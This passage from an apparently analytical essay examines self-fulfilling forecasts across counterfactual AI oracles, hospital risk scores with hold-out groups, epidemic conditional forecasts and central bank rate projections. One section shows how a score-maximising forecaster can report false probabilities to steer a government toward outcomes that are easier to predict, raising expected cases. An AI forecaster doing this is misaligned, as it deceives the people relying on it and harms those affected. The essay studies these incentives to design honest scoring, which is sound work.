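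In the startup example, this recursion has no obvious starting point. The series of backup oracles led to 0.1 because its last member had no backup and answered 0.4, but an endless series has no last member. If every replacement gives the same answer, then 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all satisfy the recursion. Assuming the forecaster does not exist therefore brings back the choice the founder was trying to avoid.

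The recursion is blocked only if the imagined world contains no such forecasters or people ignore them all. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recommends adding this condition to the assumption that nobody sees the system's own predictions. The resulting world may be too different from ours for forecasts about it to be useful. Rubi and Johannes suggest that research produced in a world without AI could still be valuable here, but that such a world would not produce a good policy for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

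Deciding which forecasters the imagined world should leave out is also hard. Automated systems already make predictions that can be self-fulfilling, but people created asset bubbles without any machines. If only AI is excluded, investors can still follow the forecasts of human analysts. Excluding everyone who makes predictions would remove all the investors too, because investing involves prediction.

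Another difficulty, raised in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, is that people are unlikely to ignore powerful forecasting systems. A system that has to explain why people ignored them might conclude that something strange had happened, such as a deceptive AI interfering. Developers also cannot use random erasure to correct the system's picture of a world where such forecasters are impossible, because they cannot randomly assign some of their questions to that world.

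Rubi and Johannes offer a compromise in which the system assumes that a much simpler oracle with fixed answers has replaced it. This stops the recursion and keeps the imagined world close to ours, but somebody has to choose the fixed answers. The startup's chance of success is 0.9 if the replacement always announces 0.9, and about 0.42 if it always announces 0.5.

### Several oracles at once

Random erasure can fail even if everyone follows the rule against asking again. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will see its own answer but people will see the other oracle's. If one forecast is not a fixed point, the other oracle adjusts to it, so the two can settle only on self-consistent forecasts.

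Suppose two laboratories, A and B, forecast the profit of the fictional company 20, and investors react to the average of the forecasts they see. When an erasure hides A's forecast, investors still read B's, and the company earns 4.2 plus 60% of B's forecast. A's oracle learns to forecast that amount, and B's oracle learns in the same way from A's published forecasts. If both start at 6, they move to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually to 10.5. Each laboratory has followed Armstrong and O'Rourke's procedure correctly, but neither oracle forecasts the undisturbed profit of 6.

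Independent random draws barely help. If each laboratory hides one forecast in a hundred, both forecasts are hidden together only once in ten thousand questions, and the two oracles settle at about 10.4. In the original experiment, the persistent error on published forecasts showed that the oracle was describing a world without them. Here the published forecasts are almost exactly right, and developers could mistake this for better forecasting.

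A commenter on Dai's post noticed that the problem arises because the oracles do not coordinate their random draws. If a shared draw hid both forecasts at once, both oracles would learn to answer 6. Competing laboratories would therefore have to agree to withhold their answers to the same questions. If investors also followed the forecast of a bank outside the agreement, both oracles would count that forecast's influence as part of the company's undisturbed profit.

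## Withholding risk scores from some patients: the same idea in hospitals

Hospitals that use risk scores face the problem that random erasure was meant to solve. Suppose a score gives a certain kind of patient a 30% risk of a heart attack. Doctors treat everyone whose score is above 20%, and treatment halves the risk, so only 15% of these patients have heart attacks. A few years later the hospital retrains the score on its recent records. The new score for such patients is 15%, doctors stop treating them, and the risk returns to 30%. The next retraining brings back the original score, and doctors start treating these patients again.

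Each new score correctly summarises the records, but those records come from patients whose doctors were responding to the previous score. As in the school example, no score matches the outcomes that follow when doctors use it.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues analyse what happens when doctors respond gradually instead of at a threshold in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). They assume that a higher score always leads to more treatment and lower risk. The reaction function then slopes downwards everywhere, so exactly one score is self-consistent, whereas the startup had three. Repeated retraining reaches that score if doctors respond weakly enough. If raising the score by one percentage point lowers the risk by a point or more, the scores end up alternating between two values.

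An example adapted from *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows both results. A patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment. Doctors increase treatment in proportion to the score until they reach the full amount, at a score of 60% in one version of the example and 40% in the other.

| Retraining | Score if full treatment starts at 60% | Score if full treatment starts at 40% |
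|---|---|---|
| original score | 50% | 50% |
| first | 17% | 10% |
| second | 39% | 40% |
| third | 24% | 10% |
| fourth | 34% | 40% |
| many | 30% | alternates between 10% and 40% |

The score of 30% is accurate once doctors have acted on it, because it leads them to give half the full treatment. But Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that an untreated risk of 50% would suggest stronger treatment. The retrained score correctly predicts the risk that remains after the treatment it prompts, but it is a poor guide to who needs help.

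### Leaving some patients without a score

Liley and colleagues briefly suggested a remedy, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues developed. The hospital chooses some patients at random and computes no score for them. Their doctors can still offer all the usual treatments. The hospital then trains the next model only on this hold-out group. It can't use untreated patients who had a score instead, because their doctors had reasons for not treating them, such as a low score.

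The new model estimates the baseline, which here means the risk under ordinary care without a score. This can be well below the risk without treatment, since doctors treat many patients even without a score.

As with the startup, a hospital generally cannot work out the baseline from records of scored cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that even a complete record of treatments would not show how much the score influenced each decision.

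A larger hold-out group improves the next model but leaves more patients without a score. If a cycle of training and use involves N patients, n of them in the hold-out group, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n others. The cost might be the number of cases of a disease. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, but more and more slowly.

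Suppose that k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the harm per patient with unlimited training data and a measures how much a small group worsens the model. Total harm is lowest when n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)). If the number of patients, N, quadruples, the best group size only doubles, so the share of patients without a score halves. The best group is also smaller when going without a score does more harm.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, or about 400,000 pregnancies per model. One estimate of the best size for the group without scores was 10,271 women, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438 and an expected 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia. A second method, which made fewer assumptions about how k₂(n) falls, gave 13,313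 women and 8,164 cases. Adding about 3,000 women therefore barely changes the expected number of cases, and the paper advises erring on the large side.

The paper gives the risk without a score as 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another. These figures imply that the 10,271 women would have roughly 15 to 30 more cases of pre-eclampsia than if they had received scores. All these numbers are illustrative, because the researchers did not have the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how the model improves with training.

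### Why hospitals have not adopted it

No health service appears to have retrained a score on a hold-out group. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) calls the method "not yet standard" and leaves open whether Britain's National Health Service could run it. The paper does cite a randomised trial in Wales that gave general practices, in stages, a risk score for emergency admissions. The purpose of that trial was to measure the effects of having a score, not to collect data for retraining.

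Scotland has avoided the problem by not retraining. Its SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of emergency admission to hospital within a year, and family doctors can look it up. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that the third version ran from 2013 to 2023 without an update, and describes a similar plan for the fourth. The researchers trained a model on data up to May 2014 and found no significant loss of accuracy when it made new predictions up to May 2017. This is good evidence that a fixed model can stay accurate for several years. But doctors could already see the third version's scores during the test period, so the result does not show how well the model predicts risk in a population without scores.

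Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out group could be defensible for SPARRA, because an emergency admission is usually not imminent and the score is only a small part of a doctor's decision. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. Withholding those alerts could lead to deaths, and the patients affected are too ill to consent. Hold-out groups are hardest to justify for the scores that most need them, because a score that prompts life-saving treatment also distorts the records most.

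Asking for consent creates a statistical problem too, because volunteers differ from other patients and a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Hospitals also cannot use the usual justification for a randomised trial, that nobody yet knows which treatment is better, because they would be withholding the score from some patients while believing that it helps.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives eventually leave the whole population with worse scores. Their argument depends on the underlying risks changing over time. If the risks stay the same, the hospital can keep its original model, and nobody has to go without a score.

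### Accurate for which treatment?

A hold-out group does not help if ordinary care already hides the danger. In a Pittsburgh study, a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had a history of asthma. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to discharge, they would have sent home the people who most needed a hospital bed. Asthma patients in a hold-out group would have shown the same low risk, because doctors would have admitted them without a score.

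In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) use this case to argue that "accurate" is ambiguous when predictions guide treatment. Suppose 2% of asthma patients die if doctors admit them and 20% die if doctors send them home. If doctors have been admitting 95% of them, the recorded death rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. Now suppose doctors start to rely on the predicted risk, admitting everyone above 15%, nobody below 5% and half of those in between.

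| Prediction | What it describes | Deaths after doctors act on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | past care | 20% |
| 20% | being sent home | 2% |
| 11% | the effect of predicting 11% | 11% |
| 2% if admitted, 20% if sent home | each treatment | 2% |

Only the 11% prediction is self-consistent, and it leads to nine more deaths per hundred patients than the 20% prediction. Zezulka and Genin object to this kind of accuracy because the forecaster achieves it by confusing the doctors.

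They recommend predicting the outcome under each available treatment, which statisticians call potential outcomes. The pair of figures in the last row remains correct whatever the doctors decide, because publishing it affects which treatment a patient gets, not how well either treatment works. Doctors who disagree about who should have a scarce bed can use the same pair. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge possible exceptions. For example, staff might become complacent about an admitted patient with a good prognosis, or a patient who overhears a bad one might respond less well to treatment.

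Potential outcomes are harder to learn because each patient's record shows the result of only one treatment. Developers usually have to assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If doctors admit patients who look very ill and nobody records how they looked, admission will seem more dangerous than it is. Chislett and colleagues consider existing health records too incomplete for this approach. With SPARRA, developers also have no fixed list of treatments to compare, because doctors can respond to a high score in many ways.

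### When accuracy conceals harm

Hospitals often monitor a model by checking whether it still ranks patients correctly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a harmful model can pass this check. In its example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

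Suppose that with radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months, and that without it, only 30% of the fast-growing group do. If the new policy withholds radiotherapy from that group, the survival gap widens from 20 percentage points to 40. The model then ranks patients better than before because more patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

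Conversely, a model that helps patients can become less accurate. If doctors begin treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated, and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and the model ranks patients' risk less accurately. A hospital that drops models when their accuracy declines could therefore drop useful models and keep harmful ones.

Comparing predicted with observed survival would reveal the radiotherapy problem, since the model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 30% do. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for their simplified setting, that a model whose predicted rates match the observed ones both before and after doctors start using it has not changed any outcomes. Such a score equals the baseline and is self-consistent, so it has been useless as a guide to treatment.

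Their evidence is proofs and simulations with plausible treatment effects, and they do not report a hospital where this happened. But the practice they worry about does occur in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid over-treating patients who are expected to do badly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a more direct route to harm, in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of a prediction that the patient will probably die.

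A hold-out group could expose such harm. In the radiotherapy example, patients who had fast-growing tumours but no score would still receive the treatment, and 50% of them would survive, compared with 30% of similar patients with scores.

### Where the comparison leaks

That comparison is possible because a hospital can withhold scores from some patients while giving them to others, and a large health service can observe thousands of patients in each group in the same year. A market forecast has no such comparison group, because next year's wheat harvest happens only once, either with a published forecast or without one. The alternative is also easier to specify in a hospital, because doctors without a score can follow existing guidelines and their own judgement, whereas the price without a forecast depends on what traders would have believed instead.

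But doctors learn from the scores they see and may apply what they learn to patients without scores. Suppose that in the heart attack example doctors learn to recognise the high-risk patients and treat 80% of them even without a score. Their risk in the hold-out group is then 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18%. A model trained on this group gives them a score of 18%, below the treatment threshold of 20%. Doctors who follow the model then stop treating high-risk patients who have scores, which is the problem the hold-out group was meant to prevent.

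Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not consider such learning a serious concern. They argue that new habits that last become part of ordinary care, so the model should include them. This is a reasonable definition of the baseline, but that baseline describes care by doctors who have already worked with the score, and in the example it misleads them about patients who still need treatment.

Competition for treatment can also let scores affect patients who don't have them. Liley and colleagues generally expect scores to redirect existing care instead of adding to it. If patients with high scores take more of the available appointments, those without scores may get fewer and have worse outcomes than if the hospital had no scoring system.

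Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving each doctor only patients with scores or only patients without them, to limit the spread of habits between the two groups. Withholding scores at whole hospitals, chosen at random, would do this and also reduce competition for appointments. Chislett and colleagues warn that the chosen hospitals may not represent the country and that patients' care would depend on where they live. The separation works only if doctors' habits fade between rounds of model training, since a doctor who used the score last year may still remember which patients it marked as high-risk.

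## Forecasting conditional on the response: epidemics and interest rates

Zezulka and Genin's advice to predict the outcome under each treatment also applies to epidemics. Suppose many cases follow with probability 0.2 if the government imposes social distancing and 0.9 if it does not. The forecaster publishes a single probability p of many cases. Worse forecasts make the government more willing to act, and it imposes distancing with probability p. The chance of many cases is then

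g(p) = 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.7p.

A self-consistent forecast must solve p = 0.9 − 0.7p, so p is 0.9/1.7, or about 0.53.

| Published forecast | Chance of distancing | Chance of many cases afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The forecast of 0.53 is true once published, but it depends on the government's readiness to impose distancing as well as on the virus. If a new minister imposed distancing with probability p/2 instead of p, the self-consistent forecast would rise to about 0.67 although the virus had not changed.

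The forecaster could instead publish both numbers, 0.2 with distancing and 0.9 without. Both remain true however the government responds.

### What the condition has to block

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define when this works. Let F be the published forecast, Y the outcome and A a variable that records the response, such as whether the government imposes distancing. The outcome given A is forecast-invariant if

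P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that somebody sets the forecast from outside. In words, for each value of A, the probabilities of the outcomes are the same whatever the forecaster publishes. A conditional forecast gives a separate forecast for each value of A. The climate projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which give future temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution, have this form.

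A forecaster can check for invariance by drawing a causal diagram of the kind Everitt and colleagues used for oracles. For invariance to hold, every chain of arrows from the forecast to the outcome has to pass through A. In the epidemic, the only chain runs from the forecast to distancing to cases, so conditioning on distancing (A) blocks it.

A must also share no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose the virus is equally likely to be mild or severe, and only the government's advisers know which. The government always imposes distancing if the virus is severe, but if it is mild, it does so only after an alarming forecast. With distancing, the probability of many cases is 0.3 if the virus is severe and 0.1 if it is mild. After an alarming forecast, the government imposes distancing in both cases, so the probability of many cases given distancing is 0.2. After a reassuring forecast, it imposes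 distancing only if the virus is severe, so that probability is 0.3. The correct number for "if the government imposes distancing" therefore depends on what the forecaster published, even though the forecast influences cases only through the government. The forecaster can fix this by giving separate numbers for the mild and the severe virus, since A may include several variables.

Boeken and colleagues prove that if A blocks every path, there is always one correct conditional forecast. They also prove that if some path avoids A, a forecaster who knows only the diagram can't be sure a correct forecast exists, because the diagram also fits a world in which publishing any forecast changes the outcome along that path and makes the forecast wrong.

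A forecaster who knows the reaction function can sometimes give a self-consistent forecast without blocking, as the single forecast of 0.53 shows. But if the government used a threshold, as the school did, and imposed distancing only when the forecast exceeded 0.5, no single number would be self-consistent. The forecasts of 0.2 with distancing and 0.9 without it would both still be true.

### How an honest forecast can lose

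The existence of a correct forecast does not give anyone a reason to report it. Suppose the scorer uses the Brier score, which is squared error for yes-or-no events, and counts many cases as 1 and few as 0. An honest forecast of an event with probability P has an expected penalty of P(1 − P). This is 0.16 with distancing, where P is 0.2, and 0.09 without it, where P is 0.9 and the outcome is easier to predict. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore wants the government to do nothing.

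If the government picks whichever option has the lower forecast, the forecaster can reduce the expected penalty by giving a false forecast for one of them. An honest report leads to distancing and an expected penalty of 0.16. If the forecaster instead reports a 0.95 chance of many cases with distancing and 0.9 without it, the government does nothing and the expected penalty falls to 0.09, while the chance of many cases rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Nobody catches the false 0.95 because the distancing never takes place. Boeken and colleagues describe a traffic forecaster who similarly predicts a false jam on an unpredictable road so that drivers take a more predictable one.

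The forecaster may even gain by misreporting the number that people can check. If a government imposes distancing unless the forecast without it is 0.8 or lower, a forecaster whose honest estimate is 0.9 can prevent distancing by reporting 0.8. The expected penalty is then 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the honest report. Making some decisions at random does not remove this incentive. If the government tosses a coin a third of the time and otherwise follows its rule, the expected penalty is about 0.15 for the honest report and 0.11 for the false one.

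Boeken and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every ordinary scoring rule under which a slightly false forecast of an easy outcome can score better than a perfect forecast of a hard one. For each such rule, people could respond to forecasts in a way that rewards dishonesty, even if A blocks every path. The theorem does not imply that every response rewards dishonesty, so someone who knows how the government will respond may find that an ordinary rule is safe.

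### Two repairs

One repair is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the person who uses the forecast. Let the government's utility be 1 if there are few cases and 0 if there are many, ignoring the cost of distancing. The expected payment is then 0.8 for an honest forecast, which leads to distancing, and only 0.1 for the forecast that prevented distancing. This repair works only if A blocks every path, the government always chooses the option that looks best according to the forecast, and whoever pays the forecaster knows the government's utility.

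Under those assumptions, honest reports earn the most, but other reports can earn just as much. A forecaster who reports 0.5 with distancing and 0.6 without it still brings about distancing, and so also earns 0.8. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy. It must be small enough that the forecaster never gives up a better outcome to earn it, so the payer must know a minimum difference in expected utility between any two options. In the epidemic the difference is 0.7, so a maximum bonus of 0.5 is safe, and the forecaster's best report for distancing is then exactly 0.2.

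The forecast for the option not taken remains unchecked. A forecaster who reports 0.2 with distancing and 0.5 without it earns as much as one who reports the true values, 0.2 and 0.9, because both reports lead the government to choose distancing. That choice is right, but a neighbouring country that has already ruled out distancing needs the second number and cannot rely on it.

The other repair keeps accuracy as the goal and removes the reward for easy questions. As in the counterfactual oracle's reward, the expected penalty for a forecast f is the variance of the outcome, here P(1 − P), plus the squared error, (f − P)². Forecasters exploit the score by steering people towards outcomes with a small variance, so Boeken and colleagues score only the squared error. Since nobody knows P, the scorer has to estimate the error from several outcomes that follow the same forecast. If many cases occur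 in a share m of n regions with distancing, the estimate for those regions is

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

With f = 0.2 and many cases in three regions out of ten, this is 0.01 − 0.023, or about −0.013. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many repetitions equals the true squared error.

This method works without blocking, provided that a correct forecast exists, and it makes no assumption about how people choose their response. It does need at least two independent outcomes for each response that occurs. Many regions given the same forecast might supply them, if infections did not cross borders. A single national decision supplies only one outcome. If every region imposes distancing, the number for no distancing again cannot be checked.

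Boeken and colleagues also discuss an older method that divides each score by the probability of the response that occurred. For this method to work, every response must be possible, and the scorer must know the probabilities or estimate them without bias, which may not be feasible. They also mention Hudson's proposal, in which several forecasters compete.

Training a model on past data is easier than paying a forecaster who might be strategic. Whatever the old model published, 20% of the regions with distancing and 90% of the others will have had many cases, so one round of retraining recovers the right pair of forecasts and further rounds don't change it. A model retrained to give a single number would swing up and down, as the hospital's scores did, before settling near 0.53. Retraining can recover the pair only if the data include both responses. In the heart attack example, doctors treated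 every patient with a score above 20%, so the hospital would have no records of how such patients fare without treatment.

### Three assumptions about interest rates

Central banks also publish conditional forecasts, but they choose the response themselves. Inflation depends on interest rates, so an inflation projection has to assume a path for the bank's rate, which the bank sets partly in response to the projection. Goodhart (2009), in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*, distinguishes three conventions. The bank can assume that its rate stays constant, follows the path investors expect, or follows a path chosen by its policy committee.

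An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Inflation next year will be 4% if the central bank leaves its interest rate unchanged, and each percentage point added to the rate lowers inflation by one point. The bank's target is 2%, and investors expect it to raise the rate by one point. The examples in the last column come from *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy* (Witmer and Jain, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper that compares nine central banks.

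| Assumption | Change in rate | Projected inflation | Banks that have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | none | 4% | European Central Bank and Bank of Japan before 2006; usually Australia before 2016 |
| Market path | +1 point | 3% | Bank of England, European Central Bank, Australia |
| Own path | +2 points | 2% | New Zealand since 1997, Norway since 2005, Sweden since 2007 |

The Bank of England has published projections under each of the first two assumptions since August 2004. The United States Federal Reserve publishes a chart of dots showing where each unnamed policymaker thinks the rate will be. The central banks of Canada and Japan publish no rate path with their projections, although the Bank of Canada releases its staff's path after five years.

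All three projections in the table are correct for the same economy, but they answer different questions. The constant-rate projection of 4% shows why the bank needs to act, much as the 30% risk of failure showed why the owner needed to repair the bridge. Its drawback is that nobody who knows the target will expect the interest rate to stay constant.

The market path is more realistic, and readers can see what the bank assumed. But in a 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, Ben Bernanke objected that a committee that disagrees with the market's path will publish a projection that may not be its best forecast. In the example, a reader who sees inflation of 3% at the end of the projection can infer that the bank intends to raise rates by more than investors expect. Witmer and Jain doubt that investors or the public would always infer this, and worry that a projection that misses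 the target could weaken confidence in the target.

In an own-path projection, the bank forecasts A as well as Y, so the projection is not a conditional forecast in the sense used for epidemics. Its 2% is a self-consistent forecast. The bank expects 2% because it will raise the rate by two points, and it chooses that rise because it leads to 2%. The most common objection is that households and firms may mistake the path for a commitment when the bank means it to depend on events. Bergstrom and Karagedikli (2014) describe this worry in a New Zealand study also called *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*.

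Sweden offers some evidence against this worry. In April 2022 its central bank, the Riksbank, published a scenario with higher inflation and showed how its interest rate might respond. By June inflation was close to that scenario, but the bank published a different rate path from the one in the scenario. Markets reacted little, perhaps because the April report had warned that the actual response might differ. This was one episode, and the result might not hold without such a warning.

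Central banks' own rate paths are also hard to produce. The Bank of Canada's Governing Council decides by consensus, and Witmer and Jain suggest that its members can agree on the outlook partly because they do not have to agree on a path. Judging by the bank's internal projections from 2000 to 2019, a path would also be little help in predicting rate changes more than one or two quarters ahead.

In theory, own-path forecasts should be the most accurate and constant-rate forecasts the least. *The Empirical (Ir)Relevance of the Interest Rate Assumption for Central Bank Forecasts* compared forecasts by the Bank of England and the Banco do Brasil under different interest rate assumptions and found hardly any significant differences in accuracy. But a constant-rate projection is meant to show what would happen if the rate stayed the same, not to predict what will happen. If it warns of a problem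 and the bank changes the rate in response, the projection will look inaccurate afterwards, even if it correctly described inflation at the old rate.

### Steering by forecasts that anticipate the steering

A central bank could rely on the expectations of private forecasters and investors instead of making its own forecasts. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, studied central banks that adjust policy to keep private inflation forecasts on target. They found that if a bank does this strictly, there is typically no outcome in which people's expectations prove correct.

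This can happen in the invented economy. Suppose that a shock will raise inflation from 2% to 3% unless the bank adds a point to its rate, and that only private forecasters can see the shock. The bank adds the point only if they predict 3%. If they do, inflation is 2%. If they anticipate the bank's response and predict 2%, the bank leaves the rate alone and inflation is 3%. The bank needs the forecasts to reveal the shock, but forecasters who expect the bank to succeed will predict 2%, which hides it.

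A bank can avoid the contradiction by raising the rate in proportion to how far the forecast exceeds 2%, but the forecast then stays above 2%. If the bank raises the rate by k points for each point of excess, the self-consistent forecast is 2 + 1/(1 + k) percent.

| Strength of response, k | Private forecast | Rise in rate | Error in rate if the bank misreads the forecast by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
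| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 2.1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 2.01% | 0.99 | 9.9 |

The closer the bank comes to hitting its target, the less the shock shows in the forecast, so small mistakes in reading the forecast lead to large mistakes in policy. Bernanke and Woodford likewise concluded that policies close to strict targeting are likely to behave badly. They also found that looser forecast-based rules are especially likely to allow many self-consistent outcomes, as in the startup example.

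Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, call this circularity the reflection problem, after Paul Samuelson's comparison of a central bank watching the markets to a monkey reacting to its reflection in a mirror. In their model, investors have private information about the economy and also hear a fashionable story about it. They try to guess what the bank will do, and the bank bases its decision partly on the average of their guesses. In the numerical example, investors give their own information a weight of two-thirds if the bank ignores the market. If the bank relies on the market entirely, that weight drops to zero and the market reflects only the fashionable story. The bank does best when it gives the market a weight of 0.63, and investors then give their own information a weight of 0.42. The market is therefore still useful to a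 bank that has other evidence and limits its reliance on prices.

Conditional forecasts would solve the circularity problem in the invented economy. If private forecasters predicted 3% inflation with the bank's interest rate unchanged and 2% with a rise of one point, the bank could see the shock and respond to it without making either forecast false. Ordinary market prices do not provide both forecasts, because investors profit from predicting the inflation that actually happens. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit structural model, which describes how the economy works and can therefore predict inflation under different policies.

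### Responses that the condition does not record

The pair of forecasts, 0.2 and 0.9, was true only because publishing them could affect cases solely through the government's response. In a real epidemic, frightened people stay at home without an order. Suppose that when the government does nothing, publishing a forecast of f for that scenario lowers the chance of many cases to 0.9 − 0.4f. Publishing 0.9 then lowers the chance to 0.54, so the forecast is false even though the government did nothing, as the forecast assumed. The self-consistent forecast is about 0.64, which depends on the public's fear as well as the virus.

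The forecaster can again block the forecast's influence on the outcome by conditioning on how much contact people have, whatever their reason for reducing it. This requires a separate forecast for each level of contact and data on contact levels in past epidemics. It also makes the forecast less useful to a government that can issue orders but cannot choose the level of contact directly. Going further and conditioning on the number of infections would guarantee a correct forecast but leave almost nothing to predict.

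Interest rate projections have a similar gap, because borrowers respond to the rates they expect as well as to today's rate. Suppose a central bank projects inflation assuming that its rate stays constant for a year. Inflation might be 4% if people also expect a constant rate, but 3.5% if they wrongly expect increases, because lenders will already be charging more for long loans. The rate is constant in both cases, so the bank's assumption is incomplete until it specifies what people believe, as "the price without the forecast" was in the asset example. Publishing the projection can change those beliefs, so fixing the rate path alone does not block the forecast's influence.

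A central bank does not always need to publish a detailed rate path. Witmer and Jain note that several paths can provide the same stimulus, and that in the Bank of Canada's models something close to the average rate matters more than the exact path. They suggest publishing the expected average over two years, although the staff's past projections of that average were often far off.

Even when the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome, some readers need a single number. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare has two chances of many cases, 0.2 with distancing and 0.9 without, so she also has to forecast the government's response. If she thinks that the government, having read the pair, is 70% likely to impose distancing, her chance of many cases is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. She can use this number safely if she keeps it to herself. If she publishes it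 and the government goes back to imposing distancing with a probability equal to the latest single forecast, the chance of distancing falls to 0.41 and the chance of many cases rises to about 0.61. Under that rule, the only number she could publish without making it false is about 0.53.

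## Least dependence and invariance to small changes, tested on the startup forecast

The hospital manager can keep her number private, but the startup's investors will read whatever the forecaster tells the founder. Only forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 remain true after the investors read them. Two rules for choosing a number seem natural. The first is to publish the forecast that the outcome depends on least, since whatever doesn't depend on the forecast presumably comes from the company. The second is to publish a forecast that still holds when it is changed slightly, since a forecast based on facts shouldn't depend on its second decimal place.

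Authors who defend either rule as a definition of fundamentals are hard to find, although machine-learning researchers and economists use rules similar to the second for other purposes. Each rule can also be interpreted in several ways, and the startup example shows how much these interpretations differ. Heitzig gives the slope of the startup's reaction function at the three self-consistent forecasts. The other startup figures below are new calculations from his formula.

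The slope measures how much the chance of success changes when the forecast changes slightly. Where the slope is 0.5, raising the forecast by two percentage points raises the chance by one. Where it is 0, the chance does not change, and where it is 1, the chance changes as much as the forecast does.

### Four meanings of least dependence

| Rule | Forecast | Chance of success afterwards | Slope |
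|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the outcome as it would have been | 0.486 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| Publish where the outcome responds least | 1 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Choose the self-consistent forecast with the smallest slope | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Choose the self-consistent forecast nearest the baseline | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Dependence can mean the difference between what happens after a forecast is published and what would have happened without it. Publishing 0.486 removes that difference, because the startup then succeeds with probability 0.4, the same as with no forecast. But the forecast is false, and saying nothing would also leave the probability at 0.4, without misleading anyone. The same problem arises with Armstrong and O'Rorke's fictional companies, where keeping company 20's profit at 6 requires a false forecast of 3.

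Dependence can also mean how much the startup's chance of success responds to a small change in the forecast. It responds least at a forecast of 1, where the slope is 0.16. The company then succeeds 95% of the time, so this forecast is false too. The forecast raises the chance of success by 55 percentage points, the largest change any forecast produces, so a weak response to small changes doesn't mean the forecast has had little effect.

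This rule's answer also depends on the units. If the forecaster uses the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability, the slope falls to zero as the forecast approaches either 0 or 1, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. If the forecaster uses the probability, the slope for the fictional companies is 0.6 everywhere, so the rule gives no answer.

Restricting the choice to self-consistent forecasts solves both problems. The forecast is then true, and its slope is the same whether measured in odds or probabilities. The slope is smallest at 0.1, where it is 0.49, compared with 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9.

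Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example about a bank run that has the same shape. The chance of a run after a published forecast p is

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with slopes of about 0.4, 1.2 and 0.6 respectively. The slope is again smallest at 0.1, but here a forecast of 0.1 means the bank will probably survive, whereas in the startup example it meant the startup would probably fail.

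We can't learn much about the bank or the company from either result. The slope at 0.1 measures how much people's reactions change when a low forecast changes slightly. Suppose the startup's investors became more nervous about bad news, so that the slope at 0.1 rose above 0.79. The rule would then switch from 0.1 to 0.9, and the company would probably succeed instead of probably failing, even though the product, the market and the founder had not changed.

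Choosing the self-consistent forecast nearest the baseline avoids this, because it doesn't use the slopes. With a baseline of 0.4, the distances to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the answer is again 0.1, but the agreement is a coincidence. If the baseline were 0.6 and the reaction function stayed the same, the nearest self-consistent forecast would be 0.8, which has the steepest slope of the three, while the one with the smallest slope would still be 0.1.

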